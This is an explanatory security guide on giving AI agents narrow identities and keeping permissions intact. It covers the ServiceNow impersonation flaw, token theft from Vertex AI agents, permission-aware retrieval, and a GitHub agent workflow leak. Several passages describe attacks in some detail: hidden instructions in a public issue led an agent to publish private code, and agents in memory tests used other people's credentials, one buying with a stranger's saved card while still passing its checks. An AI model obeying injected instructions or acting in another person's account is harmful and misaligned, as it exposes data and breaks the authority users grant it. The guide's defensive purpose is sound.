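A job that reconciles refunds every night has no user whose permissions it could use, so it needs its own identity. Microsoft recommends the same for monitoring and other background work. The job's account should have only the permissions the job uses. It should also be separate from the support agent's account, because sharing one would give each program the other's permissions.

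If one of forty clerks obtains an improper refund through the agent's shared account, the payment records show only the agent. The application can record who made each request, but an investigator then has to match those records to the payment records, and the payment service still can't refuse a request based on which clerk made it.

Delegation fixes both problems without a second set of rules to maintain. When Ana moves to another department and loses her support role, the agent loses that role's permissions whenever it acts for her. But the agent also receives permissions unrelated to the request. An administrator who asks for a summary of her email might lend the agent the right to delete accounts, and an instruction injected into one of the emails could make the agent delete them.

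One reason to give agents fewer rights than their users is that the same permission carries more risk when an agent uses it. A company that lets an employee read every customer record relies partly on her judgement, its ability to discipline her, and the time it takes a person to read records. An agent may follow an instruction hidden in a ticket and can fetch thousands of records before anyone notices. Jones and colleagues take a similar view of delegation in general and suggest narrow scopes and short lifetimes to limit abuse.

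The argument has limits, because staff may press for a broad role that removes the protection if an agent can't finish ordinary work. An agent also sometimes needs a right that its users lack. For example, a strict intersection of the agent's and user's permissions would stop the support agent from checking the table of courier delays. The operator can instead create a tool that reads the table under the tool's own account and returns only the expected delivery date. This keeps the exception small and makes it visible in the tool's grant.

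Intersection takes the most work to maintain because somebody has to define *T(t)* for each kind of task, often without knowing the minimal set of permissions in advance, and update it when the work changes. A company could start by intersecting only the user's and agent's permissions for all requests, which needs no task policies, then add task policies, beginning with actions that move money, change permissions or expose other people's data.

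### The ServiceNow flaw, CVE-2025-12420

Delegation also depends on knowing who the user is. ServiceNow sells a platform that large organisations use for internal work such as support tickets and equipment orders. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, follows workflows that developers have defined, and its Now Assist AI Agents application adds agents that can plan and carry out tasks. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that someone without an account could use the chatbot's external interface to act as any user and, through an agent, become an administrator.

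The interface lets employees talk to Virtual Agent from programs such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. It uses a secret to authenticate the connecting program, then links the person in the conversation to a ServiceNow account. New connections that came with Now Assist AI Agents weakened both steps. They used the same fixed secret in every customer's installation, so a secret learned from one would work in the others. They identified the person by email address, without a password or second factor. The sender's requests then ran under the account with that address.

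By itself, the impersonation had limited uses. An attacker could message support staff in an administrator's name, but the replies went to an address the attacker didn't control.

The agents made the flaw far more serious. Costello found an internal workflow that could start any active agent if the user had the necessary permissions, even an agent the customer had not made available in a chat channel. ServiceNow's official interface for outside agents required a login before reaching this workflow, but the chatbot's interface did not.

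One of the example agents that ServiceNow shipped to customers could create records in arbitrary tables. Impersonating an administrator, Costello had it create a new user and then a record that gave this user the administrator role. He could then reset the new account's password and log in. The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but it accepted the answer through the same conversation, so he could approve the changes without seeing the questions.

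The false identity set *G(u)* to an administrator's rights, so a check on the user's permissions would pass. Only the agent's own limits or a task policy could still have prevented the escalation. If the agent had been able to create only support tickets, the attacker could have done no more than create unwanted ones. ServiceNow's own classification fits this reading. *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, shows that the company categorized the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges" and rated its severity 9.3 out of 10.

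AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October by changing the connections' secrets and removing the example agent. According to ServiceNow's description in the NVD entry, the company updated hosted installations that month and provided updates to customers who run their own. Those customers need at least version 5.1.18 or 5.2.19 of Now Assist AI Agents, and 3.15.2 or 4.0.4 of the Virtual Agent API, depending on the series they use.

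ServiceNow published its advisory on 12 January 2026. Red Hot Cyber's *ServiceNow AI Vulnerability CVE-2025-12420* (2026) reports that the company was not aware of any exploitation against customers' installations, and The Hacker News also reported no evidence of attacks. Attacks could still have gone unnoticed, because a malicious request would have run under a real user's name.

The updates do not correct similar settings that customers made themselves. AppOmni, which sells a product for securing ServiceNow's agents, recommends requiring a second factor when the platform links an outside person to an account, which would have stopped the impersonation. The administrator has to make sure that the linking script performs the check, because changing the setting alone has no effect. Requiring single sign-on for ordinary logins would not have been enough, since the agent could have changed the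 login settings or created another way in.

A signed statement from an identity provider is much harder to forge than an email address. In the enterprise sign-in that Anthropic documents for MCP servers, the authorisation server first checks that the statement comes from the provider registered for that customer and verifies its signature. It also checks the statement's audience, client and expiry time before issuing a token.

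### Identities issued to agents

To apply separate limits to an agent, a system needs to give it its own identity. Microsoft now offers such identities through Entra Agent ID, a service available to all customers of Entra, its system for managing an organisation's accounts. The service also supports agents that run on Amazon's and Google's clouds. It gives each agent a *sponsor*, a person responsible for the agent, and can transfer this role automatically when the sponsor leaves. Administrators can write access rules for agents that work alone and for agents that act on behalf of users.

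In Microsoft Entra, each agent identity comes from a template called a *blueprint*. The blueprint holds the credentials, and the agent identity holds the permissions. To reach a resource, the blueprint obtains a token for one agent identity, and the agent identity exchanges it for a token that the resource accepts. When the agent acts for a user, it must also present the user's token, which must have the blueprint as its audience, according to Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows*. Entra checks both tokens before it issues the final one.

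This arrangement can replace a shared account with a named identity for each agent, but it also puts the credentials for many agents in one place. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) describes roughly 460 tests of who could change these objects. A blueprint's owner could add a new credential to it and then act as any of its agents. In one demonstration, an agent had permission to assign roles, and the owner used that agent to become Global Administrator, the most powerful role in the organisation. The weakness comes from how ownership and permissions are assigned, so operators have to correct it themselves. On the access map, a blueprint's owner should have a credential edge to every agent created from it. So should anyone with the Agent ID Administrator or AI Administrator role, because both roles could make the same changes.

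Microsoft also applies the principle that agents should have fewer rights than people. For example, it does not allow an agent to be a Global Administrator. But when Compass Security tried to give an agent 1,041 different permissions across 79 services, Entra blocked only 97. The 944 allowed permissions included six that the testers consider dangerous, some of which let an agent assign roles. Entra blocked one broad permission to change applications but allowed another that can also be used to add credentials to them. In Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, Compass Security found no restrictions on the roles that agents could receive, including Owner.

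A company that supplies an agent can keep the agent's blueprint and credentials while the agent works in a customer's organisation. Anyone who holds those credentials can create more agents there, and the new agents can inherit permissions that the customer approved for the blueprint. The customer therefore has to trust the supplier to protect a credential that the customer cannot see or replace.

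Inherited permissions do not appear on the agent identity, so to calculate *G(a)*, an auditor has to combine the agent's direct grants with the permissions that the blueprint allows it to inherit and the organisation has approved. According to Microsoft, agent identities appear as ordinary applications in the activity logs of Graph, its interface to company data, and the accounts that some agents use appear as ordinary users. To find the agents' requests, an investigator has to match these entries against Entra's sign-in logs.

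## Replacing the default identities of cloud AI platforms

Cloud platforms can supply a default identity for the agents they run, so a company may never choose one itself. On Google Cloud this is often a *service agent*, a service account that Google creates and manages to let one of its services reach the customer's resources. In 2026, two groups of security researchers showed that the default service agents on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI systems, could give people far more access than their own roles did. Google still uses such a default for agents, but operators can replace it.

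Google has since renamed the products. ITPro's *Google expands Gemini Enterprise, consolidates Vertex AI services to simplify agent deployment* reports that the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform has absorbed Vertex AI. Google's service for running agents, which both studies call Agent Engine, is now called Agent Runtime.

### How code on a machine obtains a token

An agent needs credentials to call a model, write logs and read files. A developer could put a key in the agent's code, but anyone who read the code could copy the key, which might work for years. Cloud platforms avoid this by attaching an identity to the machine that runs the agent. When the agent has to read a file, the process goes like this:

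1. The agent's code, or a software library that it uses, sends a request to the *metadata service*, which the provider runs at an internal address that only the machine can reach.
2. The metadata service returns a short-lived access token for the attached account.
3. The code sends the token to the storage service along with its request.
4. The storage service checks what the account may do, and returns the file if the account may read it.

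The metadata service requires no password because it treats any request from the machine as coming from the attached account. It can't distinguish a request made by the provider's own library from one made by a line of code that somebody has added to one of the agent's tools. Such a request isn't suspicious in itself. In June 2026, for example, Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* included a small sample agent that reads a project number from the metadata service.

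Anyone who can change an agent's code can therefore act as the identity attached to the agent. Ben, the developer in the access map, only has to add code that requests a token, and the code can request another when the first expires.

### From updating an agent to reading everyone's chats

In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) describe two such routes on Vertex AI, which they found while working for the security company XM Cyber.

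One of them begins with permission to update an existing agent on Agent Engine. Google's Agent Development Kit packs an agent's Python code into a file and places it in a storage bucket, a container for files, from which the platform loads it. The agent's tools can contain any Python code. Shparaga and Hasson changed a currency-conversion tool so that it gave them control of the machine once somebody called it. They then obtained a token for the Reasoning Engine Service Agent, the identity that Google attaches by default. (A "reasoning engine" is the platform's term for a deployed agent.)

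They needed no storage permissions in the project, because the platform also accepted packed code from a public bucket in any account. Removing a developer's storage access would therefore not have closed this route.

The service agent could read every chat session in the project, the memories that agents had saved, and the files in the project's storage buckets. It could probably also create, change and delete memories, since its role included every operation on them and Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* lists these three among the operations. An attacker might therefore alter what an agent remembers about a customer, although Shparaga and Hasson report only read access.

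This route works only if the attacker already has the right to update an agent and somebody, who can be the attacker, calls the altered tool. Even then, the default role let the service agent list and read stored files but not change them.

### From a read-only role to an administrator shell

The other route starts with less access. Ray is a software library that spreads computing work across many machines, and Vertex AI can run a group of these machines, called a cluster, for a customer. One machine, the head node, coordinates the rest. Google automatically attached another identity, the Custom Code Service Agent, to the head node.

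Shparaga and Hasson needed only the permissions to list and view persistent resources, the category that includes Ray clusters. The Vertex AI Viewer role, which is meant for read-only access, includes both permissions. Yet Google's web console offered anyone with these permissions a link to an interactive shell on the head node. The shell ran as root, the account with full control of a machine, so Shparaga and Hasson could request the service agent's token from the metadata service.

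The token let them read and write in several services, including storage buckets, logs and BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, so a person with a read-only role could change the company's data. The route works only if the project has a Ray cluster. The token's scopes also prevented them from performing operations in Google's identity and access management (IAM) system, such as obtaining tokens for other accounts, even though the service agent's role included permission to obtain such tokens.

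### Unit 42's malicious agent

In March 2026, Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, published *Double Agents*, a study of what a malicious agent could do in Vertex AI. The group had earlier shown a way to steal models from the platform. For the new study, the researchers built an agent with a tool that requested the service agent's credentials from the metadata service and returned them in its answer. They then deployed the agent in their own project.

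The attacker in this study either has permission to deploy an agent or writes an agent that someone else deploys. An attacker who only writes the agent needs no permissions in the customer's project. Unit 42 warns that developers now share ready-made agents so easily that attackers can disguise malware as a useful agent. Restricting who may update agents does not help if an authorised developer installs such an agent without reading its code.

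The researchers could use the credentials to list and read every storage bucket in the project. Working independently, Shparaga and Hasson also found that the same service agent had excessive storage permissions.

The credentials also worked on Google's side of the platform. The deployment logs had included the names of private repositories that hold container images, the packaged software from which the platform starts an agent. An ordinary user account could not open these repositories, but the service agent's credentials let the researchers download the images and list others they had not known about. The researchers could also read buckets in the *tenant project*, a project that Google owns and uses to run a single deployment. A build file there contained the name of another internal bucket, which they tried to open without success.

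SecurityWeek's *Google Addresses Vertex Security Issues After Researchers Weaponize AI Agents* describes this as "unrestricted access" to the Google project that hosts Vertex AI. In Unit 42's narrower account, the researchers could read restricted software but could not open everything they found. Google told them that its controls prevent the service agent from changing production images. An attacker could not have used these credentials to plant altered software in other customers' agents.

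### How roles and scopes limit each other

A token works only where the account's roles and the token's OAuth scopes both allow the operation. For a token *k* issued to an account *y*,

$$\text{Usable}(k) = G(y) \cap S(k),$$

where *G(y)* is again the set of permissions that the account's roles carry, and *S(k)* is the set that the token's scopes let its holder exercise. The two studies supply an example of each limit at work.

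| Token taken from | Operation | Roles allow it | Scopes allow it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray head node | Change data in BigQuery | yes | yes | works |
| Ray head node | Obtain a token for another service account | yes | no | blocked |
| Agent Engine | Read the project's storage buckets | yes | yes | works |
| Agent Engine | Read files in Google Drive | no | yes | blocked |

Agent Engine's default scopes extended beyond the cloud platform to Google Workspace, including Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and customers could not edit them. Unit 42 acknowledges that the Workspace scopes were unusable by default because the service agent had no matching permissions there, but calls their presence a structural weakness.

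This criticism is fair, because a single grant can remove the remaining limit. Suppose an administrator lets the service agent read a Drive folder so that one agent can summarise the documents in it. The scopes already allow this, so the grant immediately takes effect for every agent that runs under the same account, and for anyone who can change any of those agents' code.

The Ray case has the opposite weakness, because the service agent's role permits the takeover of other accounts and only the token's scopes block it. An auditor who read only the role or only the scopes would miss this. If Google or the customer ever ran the same workload with broader scopes, the token could be used for the takeover. The access map should therefore record both the role's permissions and the scopes for each attached identity, and list the permissions that only one of them blocks.

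### Google's response

According to Shparaga and Hasson, Google told them that both services were "working as intended" and passed their report to its product team, which would decide whether a fix was necessary.

There is a reasonable argument for this position in the case of Agent Engine. Updating an agent means supplying code for it, and that code has to run under some identity. A customer who lets a developer update an agent has decided to trust the developer's code, and can withdraw the permission.

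The argument is weaker than it looks, because Google also requires anyone who deploys an agent under a custom service account to hold the Service Account User role on that account. Shparaga and Hasson did not need that role to run code as the default service agent. With the default agent, a manager could let a developer maintain one small agent without realising that this also gave the developer access to every other agent's chat sessions.

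The Ray configuration is even harder to defend. Customers would not expect a role called Viewer to include an administrator's shell, and they cannot see the connection from the names of the two permissions.

After Unit 42's report, Google revised its documentation to explain how Vertex AI uses accounts and service agents, and recommended that customers bring their own service account. It also changed the deployment process of the Agent Development Kit, and Unit 42 says its published code may no longer work as a result. These changes don't necessarily stop code in an agent from requesting the attached account's token. The advice also doesn't help customers who don't read the new documentation and keep the default identity, although SecurityWeek reported in its headline that Google had addressed the problem.

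### The defaults in 2026

According to the version of Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* archived in August 2026, an agent on Agent Runtime still runs under the shared Reasoning Engine Service Agent unless the deployer chooses otherwise. The guide does not list the default role's permissions and refers readers to the IAM documentation. Operators who keep the default should check there whether the role can still read all storage.

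Google now recommends a separate *agent identity* for each agent. In April, Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* labelled this feature a preview, meaning it was not yet generally released. The guide had dropped the label by June, but Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents* still had it in July. A company that forbids preview features should ask Google which page is right.

An agent identity starts with much less access than the shared service agent. Its default roles let it call models, write logs, and use its own sessions, memories and isolated environments for running code. It gets no general right to read storage. According to Google Cloud's *agent identity*, other principals cannot impersonate the identity, and developers cannot create long-lived keys for it.

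Its tokens are also harder to use if stolen. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, Google ties each token to a certificate held by the agent's runtime and refuses the token if it arrives from elsewhere. This would stop an attacker from using a token copied to another computer, as Unit 42's tool made possible. Customers can switch off the protection so that agents can share tokens, but Google strongly discourages doing so.

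The certificate doesn't stop somebody who runs code inside the agent's runtime, where the token remains valid. Ben could still add a tool that reads whatever the agent is allowed to read and includes it in the answer. The identity has fewer permissions, so he would gain less than before, but the right to update the agent still needs protection.

Google Cloud does not list Ray clusters among the services that support agent identity. For anyone who doesn't need access to the machines, cluster operators should replace the Viewer role with a custom role that lacks the two persistent-resource permissions. Shparaga and Hasson published their findings in January, and Google may have changed the console since then. Opening a cluster's page under a test account with only the Viewer role would show whether the role still gives access to the machines.

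### How common default accounts are

Vertex AI Workbench provides *notebooks*, interactive documents in which data scientists write and run code. CRN India's *77% of the organisations that have GCP Vertex AI Workbench set up* cites the Cloud AI Risk Report 2025 by Tenable, a security company. Tenable found that 77% of organisations using Workbench had at least one notebook running under the default service account of Compute Engine, Google's service for virtual machines. Tenable describes this account as having more permissions than the notebook needs. The danger is the same as on Agent Engine, since anyone who can run code in the notebook can request the account's token.

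The article does not say how many organisations Tenable studied or how it chose them. The figure counts an organisation the same way whether one of its two hundred notebooks uses the default or all of them do, so it does not measure the share of notebooks at risk. It also does not cover agents or the service agents in the two Vertex AI studies. It does not compare providers, because the article mentions AWS and Azure only in a separate finding about unpatched software. The figure does suggest that customers often leave a default in place when nothing forces them to choose, and a security team could count its own notebooks that use the default in an afternoon.

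### Replacing the default

The procedure below is for Google's platform. It applies to agent identities and custom service accounts, except for step 4, which applies only to custom service accounts.

1. *Find out which identity each agent uses.* The platform's Deployments page shows it in a column called Identity. To see the roles of a service agent, the auditor has to tick "Include Google-provided role grants" on the IAM page. Anyone who forgets this box may miss the account that matters most.
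2. *Observe what the agent needs.* Switch on logging, run the agent through its normal tasks in a test project, and list the resources and operations that it uses.
3. *Create one account for this agent and grant it those permissions.* Give it access to a particular bucket instead of the whole project wherever the service allows this.
4. *Restrict who may attach the account.* Grant the Service Account User role on this account alone. If someone receives the role for a whole project, he can attach any service account in it to code of his own.
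5. *Restrict who may update the agent.* Look for everyone who has the update permission, including through a predefined role and including the automated pipelines that install new versions.
6. *Deploy the agent under the new account and test it.* Check that its ordinary tasks work and that it can no longer reach what it doesn't need.
7. *Remove roles that the old account no longer needs.* Colleagues may have added permissions to the shared service agent over the years to make some agent work.

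The agent's owner should review the list of observed operations before copying it into a role. A month of logs will not show a task that the agent performs once a year, so the owner should add what is missing. The logs can also include operations the agent does not need. If somebody misused the agent during the test, or if it routinely reads a whole folder to find one file, copying the list unchanged would make that excess access permanent.

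Following Google's advice on roles could give an agent permissions intended for its developers. Google's setup guide suggests that a custom service account "likely needs" the Agent Platform User role, which it also tells people to get if they want to use Agent Runtime themselves. Before granting this role, the operator should check whether it would let the agent update other agents. Google Cloud generally recommends custom roles because predefined ones often contain more permissions than their holders need. For example, an account that only has to get predictions from a model can have a role with that one permission, granted only on the endpoint where the model runs.

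The default role for agent identities restricts each agent to its own sessions and memories, but Google Cloud also suggests giving all agents in a project another role that covers "inference, sessions, and memory". An operator who follows this suggestion should test whether it lets one agent read another's memories.

An account for each agent matters more as the number of agents grows. If several agents share an account, it has to hold everything that any of them needs. With *n* agents that each need *m* permissions, none of them in common, each agent has access to $(n-1)m$ permissions that it doesn't need, and the total excess is

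$$n(n-1)m.$$

When three agents share one account and each needs access to a different storage bucket, they have six excess permissions in total. Ten agents sharing an account have 270 if each needs three permissions that no other agent needs. Separate accounts, each limited to what its agent needs, reduce both totals to zero. Real agents usually share some needs, such as writing logs, so the actual excess will be smaller.

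Google's predefined administrator and editor roles for the platform both include permission to update agents, so searching for the permission's name isn't enough to find everyone who has it. A customer can set an access policy on a single agent, and Pulumi's *AiReasoningEngineIamPolicy* (2026) documents how to do so with Pulumi's cloud configuration software. But a role granted for the whole project still applies to every agent in it, so the operator must remove a developer's project-wide grant before a policy on one agent can limit that developer's access. One of the settings Pulumi describes replaces any policy already on the agent, which could lock out colleagues who need access.

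Shparaga and Hasson tested the default service agent, so their result does not show whether someone who lacks the Service Account User role can update the code of an agent that already runs under a custom account. The operator can test this with an account that has only the update permission. If the update succeeds, step 4 protects only new deployments, and existing ones depend on step 5.

Some of the tests in step 6 should attempt actions that the agent isn't allowed to perform. For example, a test version of the agent can try to read a bucket unrelated to its work, and the storage service should deny the request. If a normal task fails, the error message usually includes the missing permission, and the operator can add just that one. People tend to grant a broad role instead when they are under pressure to restore a service, so it helps to test before the change reaches customers and to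 keep the previous version ready.

According to Google Cloud, companies that supply their own container images still need the old service agent to import them after the change, even if the AI agent uses another identity. The service agent must therefore keep its permission to read the image repository. Other service agents also keep powerful roles in the project. The one for notebooks can manage virtual machines, obtain tokens for service accounts and attach those accounts to machines. Neither study showed anyone taking over this service agent, but it belongs on the access map, along with the people who can run code under it.

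Two further controls can limit the damage if somebody still misuses an account. A *deny policy* blocks named operations even if a role allows them, so an administrator could stop every agent from deleting storage buckets. Google's VPC Service Controls can cut off an agent's access to the public internet, which should block an outgoing connection like the one Shparaga and Hasson used to control the machine. This would not have stopped Unit 42's tool from returning the credentials in the agent's answer. Google Cloud warns that VPC Service Controls do not work with Agent Gateway, its product for inspecting agents' traffic, so a customer may have to choose between the two.

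### The same mechanism on AWS and Azure

Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds also attach identities to machines. On AWS, an operator attaches a role to a virtual server, and code on that server gets temporary credentials from a metadata service. The attacker in the Capital One breach started from such a role.

The second version of Amazon's metadata service requires a caller to obtain a session token before requesting credentials. This stops many attacks in which an outsider gets a web application to fetch an internal address and return the result, because such an application often can't make the extra request for the token. It does not stop someone who has permission to change an agent's tools, because tool code that runs on the server can make both requests.

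To attach a role to a service on AWS, a person needs the *PassRole* permission, which serves the same purpose as Google's Service Account User role. Operators should limit this permission to named roles, because someone who can pass any role can give the most powerful one to a machine that runs their own code.

Azure calls an attached identity a *managed identity*. A system-assigned identity belongs to a single resource, and Azure deletes it with that resource, much as Google ties an agent identity to the life of one agent. A user-assigned identity exists independently, and several machines can share it, which brings back the problem of combined permissions. A new managed identity has no roles in Azure until somebody assigns them. Excess permissions therefore tend to come from the customer's own grants, which Azure did not restrict when Compass Security tested agent identities.

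## Keeping permissions on retrieved data and agent memory

An agent whose identity has few permissions can still show people data they aren't allowed to read if it gets that data from a copy. Many agents search a *retrieval index*, which holds passages from the company's documents, or an *agent memory*, which holds notes from earlier sessions. Neither keeps the original data's permissions unless whoever builds it copies them too.

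### Where retrieval loses permissions

Retrieval lets a model answer from documents that were not in its training data. A typical system works like this:

1. An indexing program reads the documents from a file server or wiki under a service account.
2. It splits them into short passages.
3. An *embedding model* turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. Passages on similar subjects get vectors that lie close together.
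4. The program stores the passages and their vectors in a *vector database*.
5. When a user asks a question, the system turns it into a vector too, and the database returns the *k* passages whose vectors are nearest.
6. The runtime adds these passages to the prompt, and the model answers from them.

Permissions can first disappear when the indexing program copies passages from files. The file server keeps an access control list (ACL) of who may read each file, but a copied passage has no ACL unless the indexing program stores one with it.

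Permissions can also be lost during the search. If the database checks only the runtime's service account, which can read the whole index, it returns the nearest passages to anyone who asks. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a restricted salary file that reaches a user because the retrieval software never compares her permissions with the file's ACL. An ordinary question about pay is enough to retrieve it, without any attempt to trick the model. The paper recommends logging the user, query and document for every retrieval so that an investigator can later find passages that went to the wrong person.

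Permissions also change after indexing. Suppose the program copies the ACLs at two o'clock every night, and a manager removes Ana from a folder at nine in the morning. The index will keep returning passages from that folder to her for another 17 hours. To prevent this, the system can check her access to each passage on the file server just before adding it to the prompt, which takes at most ten lookups when *k* is ten. The copied ACLs then only narrow the search, and the file server's current permissions determine which passages enter the prompt. People who have just gained access will still miss some passages until the next copy, but that delay doesn't expose anything.

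### Filtering before or after the search

Suppose Ana asks about broken lamps and the system should give the model ten passages. She has permission to read only three of the ten nearest passages in the whole index.

If the system filters after the search, it discards seven passages and returns three. If it filters first, it searches only what Ana may read and returns ten passages, the same three plus the next seven she may read. A separate index for her role would also return ten. *Recall* is the share of the best permitted passages that a search finds, so filtering afterwards has a recall of 30% here. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, point out that in a hospital, a missing record can change a treatment decision.

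A system that filters afterwards can compensate by fetching more candidates. Han and colleagues calculate how many from an *inflation factor*. For an index that holds the passages *D*, of which role *r* may read *D(r)*, the factor is

$$\lambda = \left\lceil \frac{|D|}{|D(r)|} \right\rceil,$$

and the search looks for $\lambda k$ passages instead of *k*. If Ana's role can read 30% of the index, the factor is 4, and 40 candidates will include 12 permitted ones on average. A role that can read only 1% needs 1,000 candidates to get ten. These averages assume that permitted passages are spread evenly across subjects. When a clerk asks about salaries, nearly all the closest passages may be restricted, and the system would have to search much further.

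Filtering first also has a drawback. Many vector databases use an index called HNSW, which links each passage to others near it, and a search follows these links towards the question. If the search skips every forbidden passage, it may fail to reach some permitted ones. Han and colleagues describe an index called ACORN that gives each passage extra links to keep the permitted ones reachable. For a small collection, comparing the question with every permitted passage is quicker.

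Separate indexes take more storage because each needs its own copy of any passage that several roles share. *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which one index per role took 27 times as much storage as a single shared index. Splitting the data further, by user or by combination of roles, increased storage more than fiftyfold but made searches less than twice as fast.

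| Design | Passages Ana gets | Forbidden passages fetched | Storage | Work per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter after the search | 3 | 7, discarded before the prompt | one copy | grows as the role's share of the index shrinks |
| Filter before the search | 10 | none | one copy | needs a suitable index or a full scan |
| One index per role | 10 | none | 27 times as much in Zhong and colleagues' test | lowest |

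Some systems fall between these designs. HoneyBee groups passages into overlapping partitions according to which roles share them. It answered queries up to six times faster than filtering after the search, while using 1.4 times the storage. In Han and colleagues' tests with users who each had one role, their method was 8 to 43 times faster than HoneyBee. They also found that a shared index with filtering after the search is more efficient when a role can read most of the collection.

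All three designs keep forbidden passages from Ana when they work correctly, but mistakes have different consequences. A developer who forgets the filter on a shared index exposes all of it, whereas a query sent to the wrong role's index exposes only that index. Filtering after the search can reveal that restricted documents exist, because Ana may notice that a common subject returns only three passages. The filter must always run before the model reads the text, because an application that checks only the finished answer may miss a restricted passage that the model has paraphrased.

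A company could reasonably start with one shared index that filters by permission before searching, and keep a separate index for the few collections, such as personnel files, where a forgotten filter would do the most harm.

### Row-level security and the administrator's key

Agents also query ordinary databases, many of which can filter rows themselves. With *row-level security*, available in PostgreSQL and SQL Server, an administrator attaches a rule to a table and the database applies it to every query. Zhong and colleagues describe a table of patient records whose rule looks up the user's roles and returns only the rows those roles may read. A similar rule on the shop's order table would limit each customer to her own orders even if the model's query asked for everyone's.

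PostgreSQL doesn't apply these rules to superusers or to accounts with the right to bypass row security. It also exempts a table's owner unless somebody has explicitly extended the rules to the owner. A developer might connect the agent through one of these accounts to avoid permission errors during testing. The rules then don't apply to any of the agent's users, even though they look correct to anyone who reads them. An auditor should check which account the agent uses, whether that account owns the tables, and whether it can bypass the rules. The auditor can then sign in as a test customer and ask for another customer's order.

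Switching to an ordinary account solves only part of the problem, because the database must still be told which user each query is for. Applications commonly put the user's identifier in a session setting that the rule reads. If the model writes its own SQL queries, it may be able to change that setting and act as another user. The runtime should take the identifier from the authenticated session and let the model supply only the values for queries written by a developer. If the model has to write whole queries, the agent can connect through a database account that has only that user's rights. The runtime also has to clear the setting before it reuses a connection, or the next user may see the previous user's rows.

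Row-level security can also reduce recall. Zhong and colleagues stored vectors in PostgreSQL and found that its row-level rules filtered results after the search. Database permissions also do not prevent people from working out a forbidden value from permitted ones. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who is not allowed to read salaries but can estimate them from hourly wages and hours worked.

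### Private code in a public comment

Checking the requester's rights is not enough when other people will read the answer. On 7 July 2026, Noma Security disclosed an attack called GitLost on GitHub Agentic Workflows. GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. The workflows let an organisation describe a task in plain text, and an AI agent carries it out when something happens in a repository (SiliconANGLE, *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories*, 2026).

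InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes how Noma's researchers tested a workflow that started when somebody assigned a GitHub issue (a reported problem or request). The workflow could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. The researchers posted an issue with hidden instructions in a public repository. The agent followed them, read a private repository and published its contents in a public comment. Nobody had to approve the comment, and the attacker needed no credentials from the organisation.

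SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* treats this flaw as a defect in GitHub's product, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes it to the workflow's configuration. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports the researchers' view that no change to the code can fix it. That is plausible for the prompt injection, since models can't reliably distinguish instructions from data. But the agent could reach the private code only because the workflow had permission to read it, and an organisation can withdraw that permission without waiting for GitHub. A workflow that takes text from the public and publishes its replies should be able to read only public repositories.

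Delegation might not have prevented the leak. The employee who assigned the issue may well have had the right to read the private repository, so an agent acting with that employee's permissions could have read it too. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes a stricter rule, under which every intended recipient must have the right to read whatever goes into an answer. For an audience *V*, the agent may then use only

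$$\text{Readable}(V) = \bigcap_{v \in V} G(v),$$

where *G(v)* is here the set of documents that person *v* may read. If Ana and Ben share a chat with the agent, it can use only documents open to both. A public comment has everybody as its audience, which leaves only public documents.

### Memory that crosses between users

An agent's memory can reveal one person's work to another even if nobody shares a file. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes an agent that serves a research group and records the methods that work well. The agent's notes on one member's crystallography experiments hint at unpublished research. When a colleague later asks what the group is doing, the agent may summarise those notes.

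The rule for audiences also applies to stored notes. If the agent writes a note from three documents, only people with permission to read all three should be able to retrieve it. This can leave most of a team unable to retrieve the notes, so it is often easier to keep each user's memory separate and have somebody deliberately publish what the team should share.

Memory is more dangerous when it contains credentials, because one user's agent can then act in another user's account. Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Whose Credential Is It?*, using AppWorld, a simulated environment in which 99 people have accounts with services such as Gmail and Amazon. They put notes of 763 past logins in one shared memory and retrieved the five nearest to each task. For 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required, the retrieved notes included another person's credential. Exposure ranged from 28.9% to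 99.6% across 54 ways of writing and searching the notes, and only a separate store for each user eliminated it.

The agents rarely used the credentials they found. A DeepSeek model acted in another person's account in three of 60 runs when the notes presented the credentials as facts about the current user, and in none of 60 when the notes described earlier sessions.

The results were much worse in a stress test where the agent's memory held only one credential for an app, which belonged to someone else but was worded as the user's record. Seven models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.7, each used the other person's account in 28 to 33 of 35 runs and changed something in it in 4 to 15 runs. Because So and colleagues chose these conditions to provoke misuse, the figures aren't estimates of how often it happens in practice. The conditions could still occur by accident, for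 instance when a new user asks for help with an app that only a colleague has used through the agent.

A test that checks only whether the agent finished its task can miss this. In one run, the DeepSeek model ignored a label naming the credential's owner, bought earbuds with that person's saved card, and still passed all nine of the task's checks.

Stating the owner at the start of each note or within its sentence reduced misuse far more than adding a label at the end. In 305 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the notes named the owner this way, misuse occurred in 92 runs without the name and in one run with it. A wrong name brought much of the misuse back, so the runtime should take the name from the authenticated session instead of letting the model write it. The recommendation from So and colleagues is to use this wording as a second layer behind access control.

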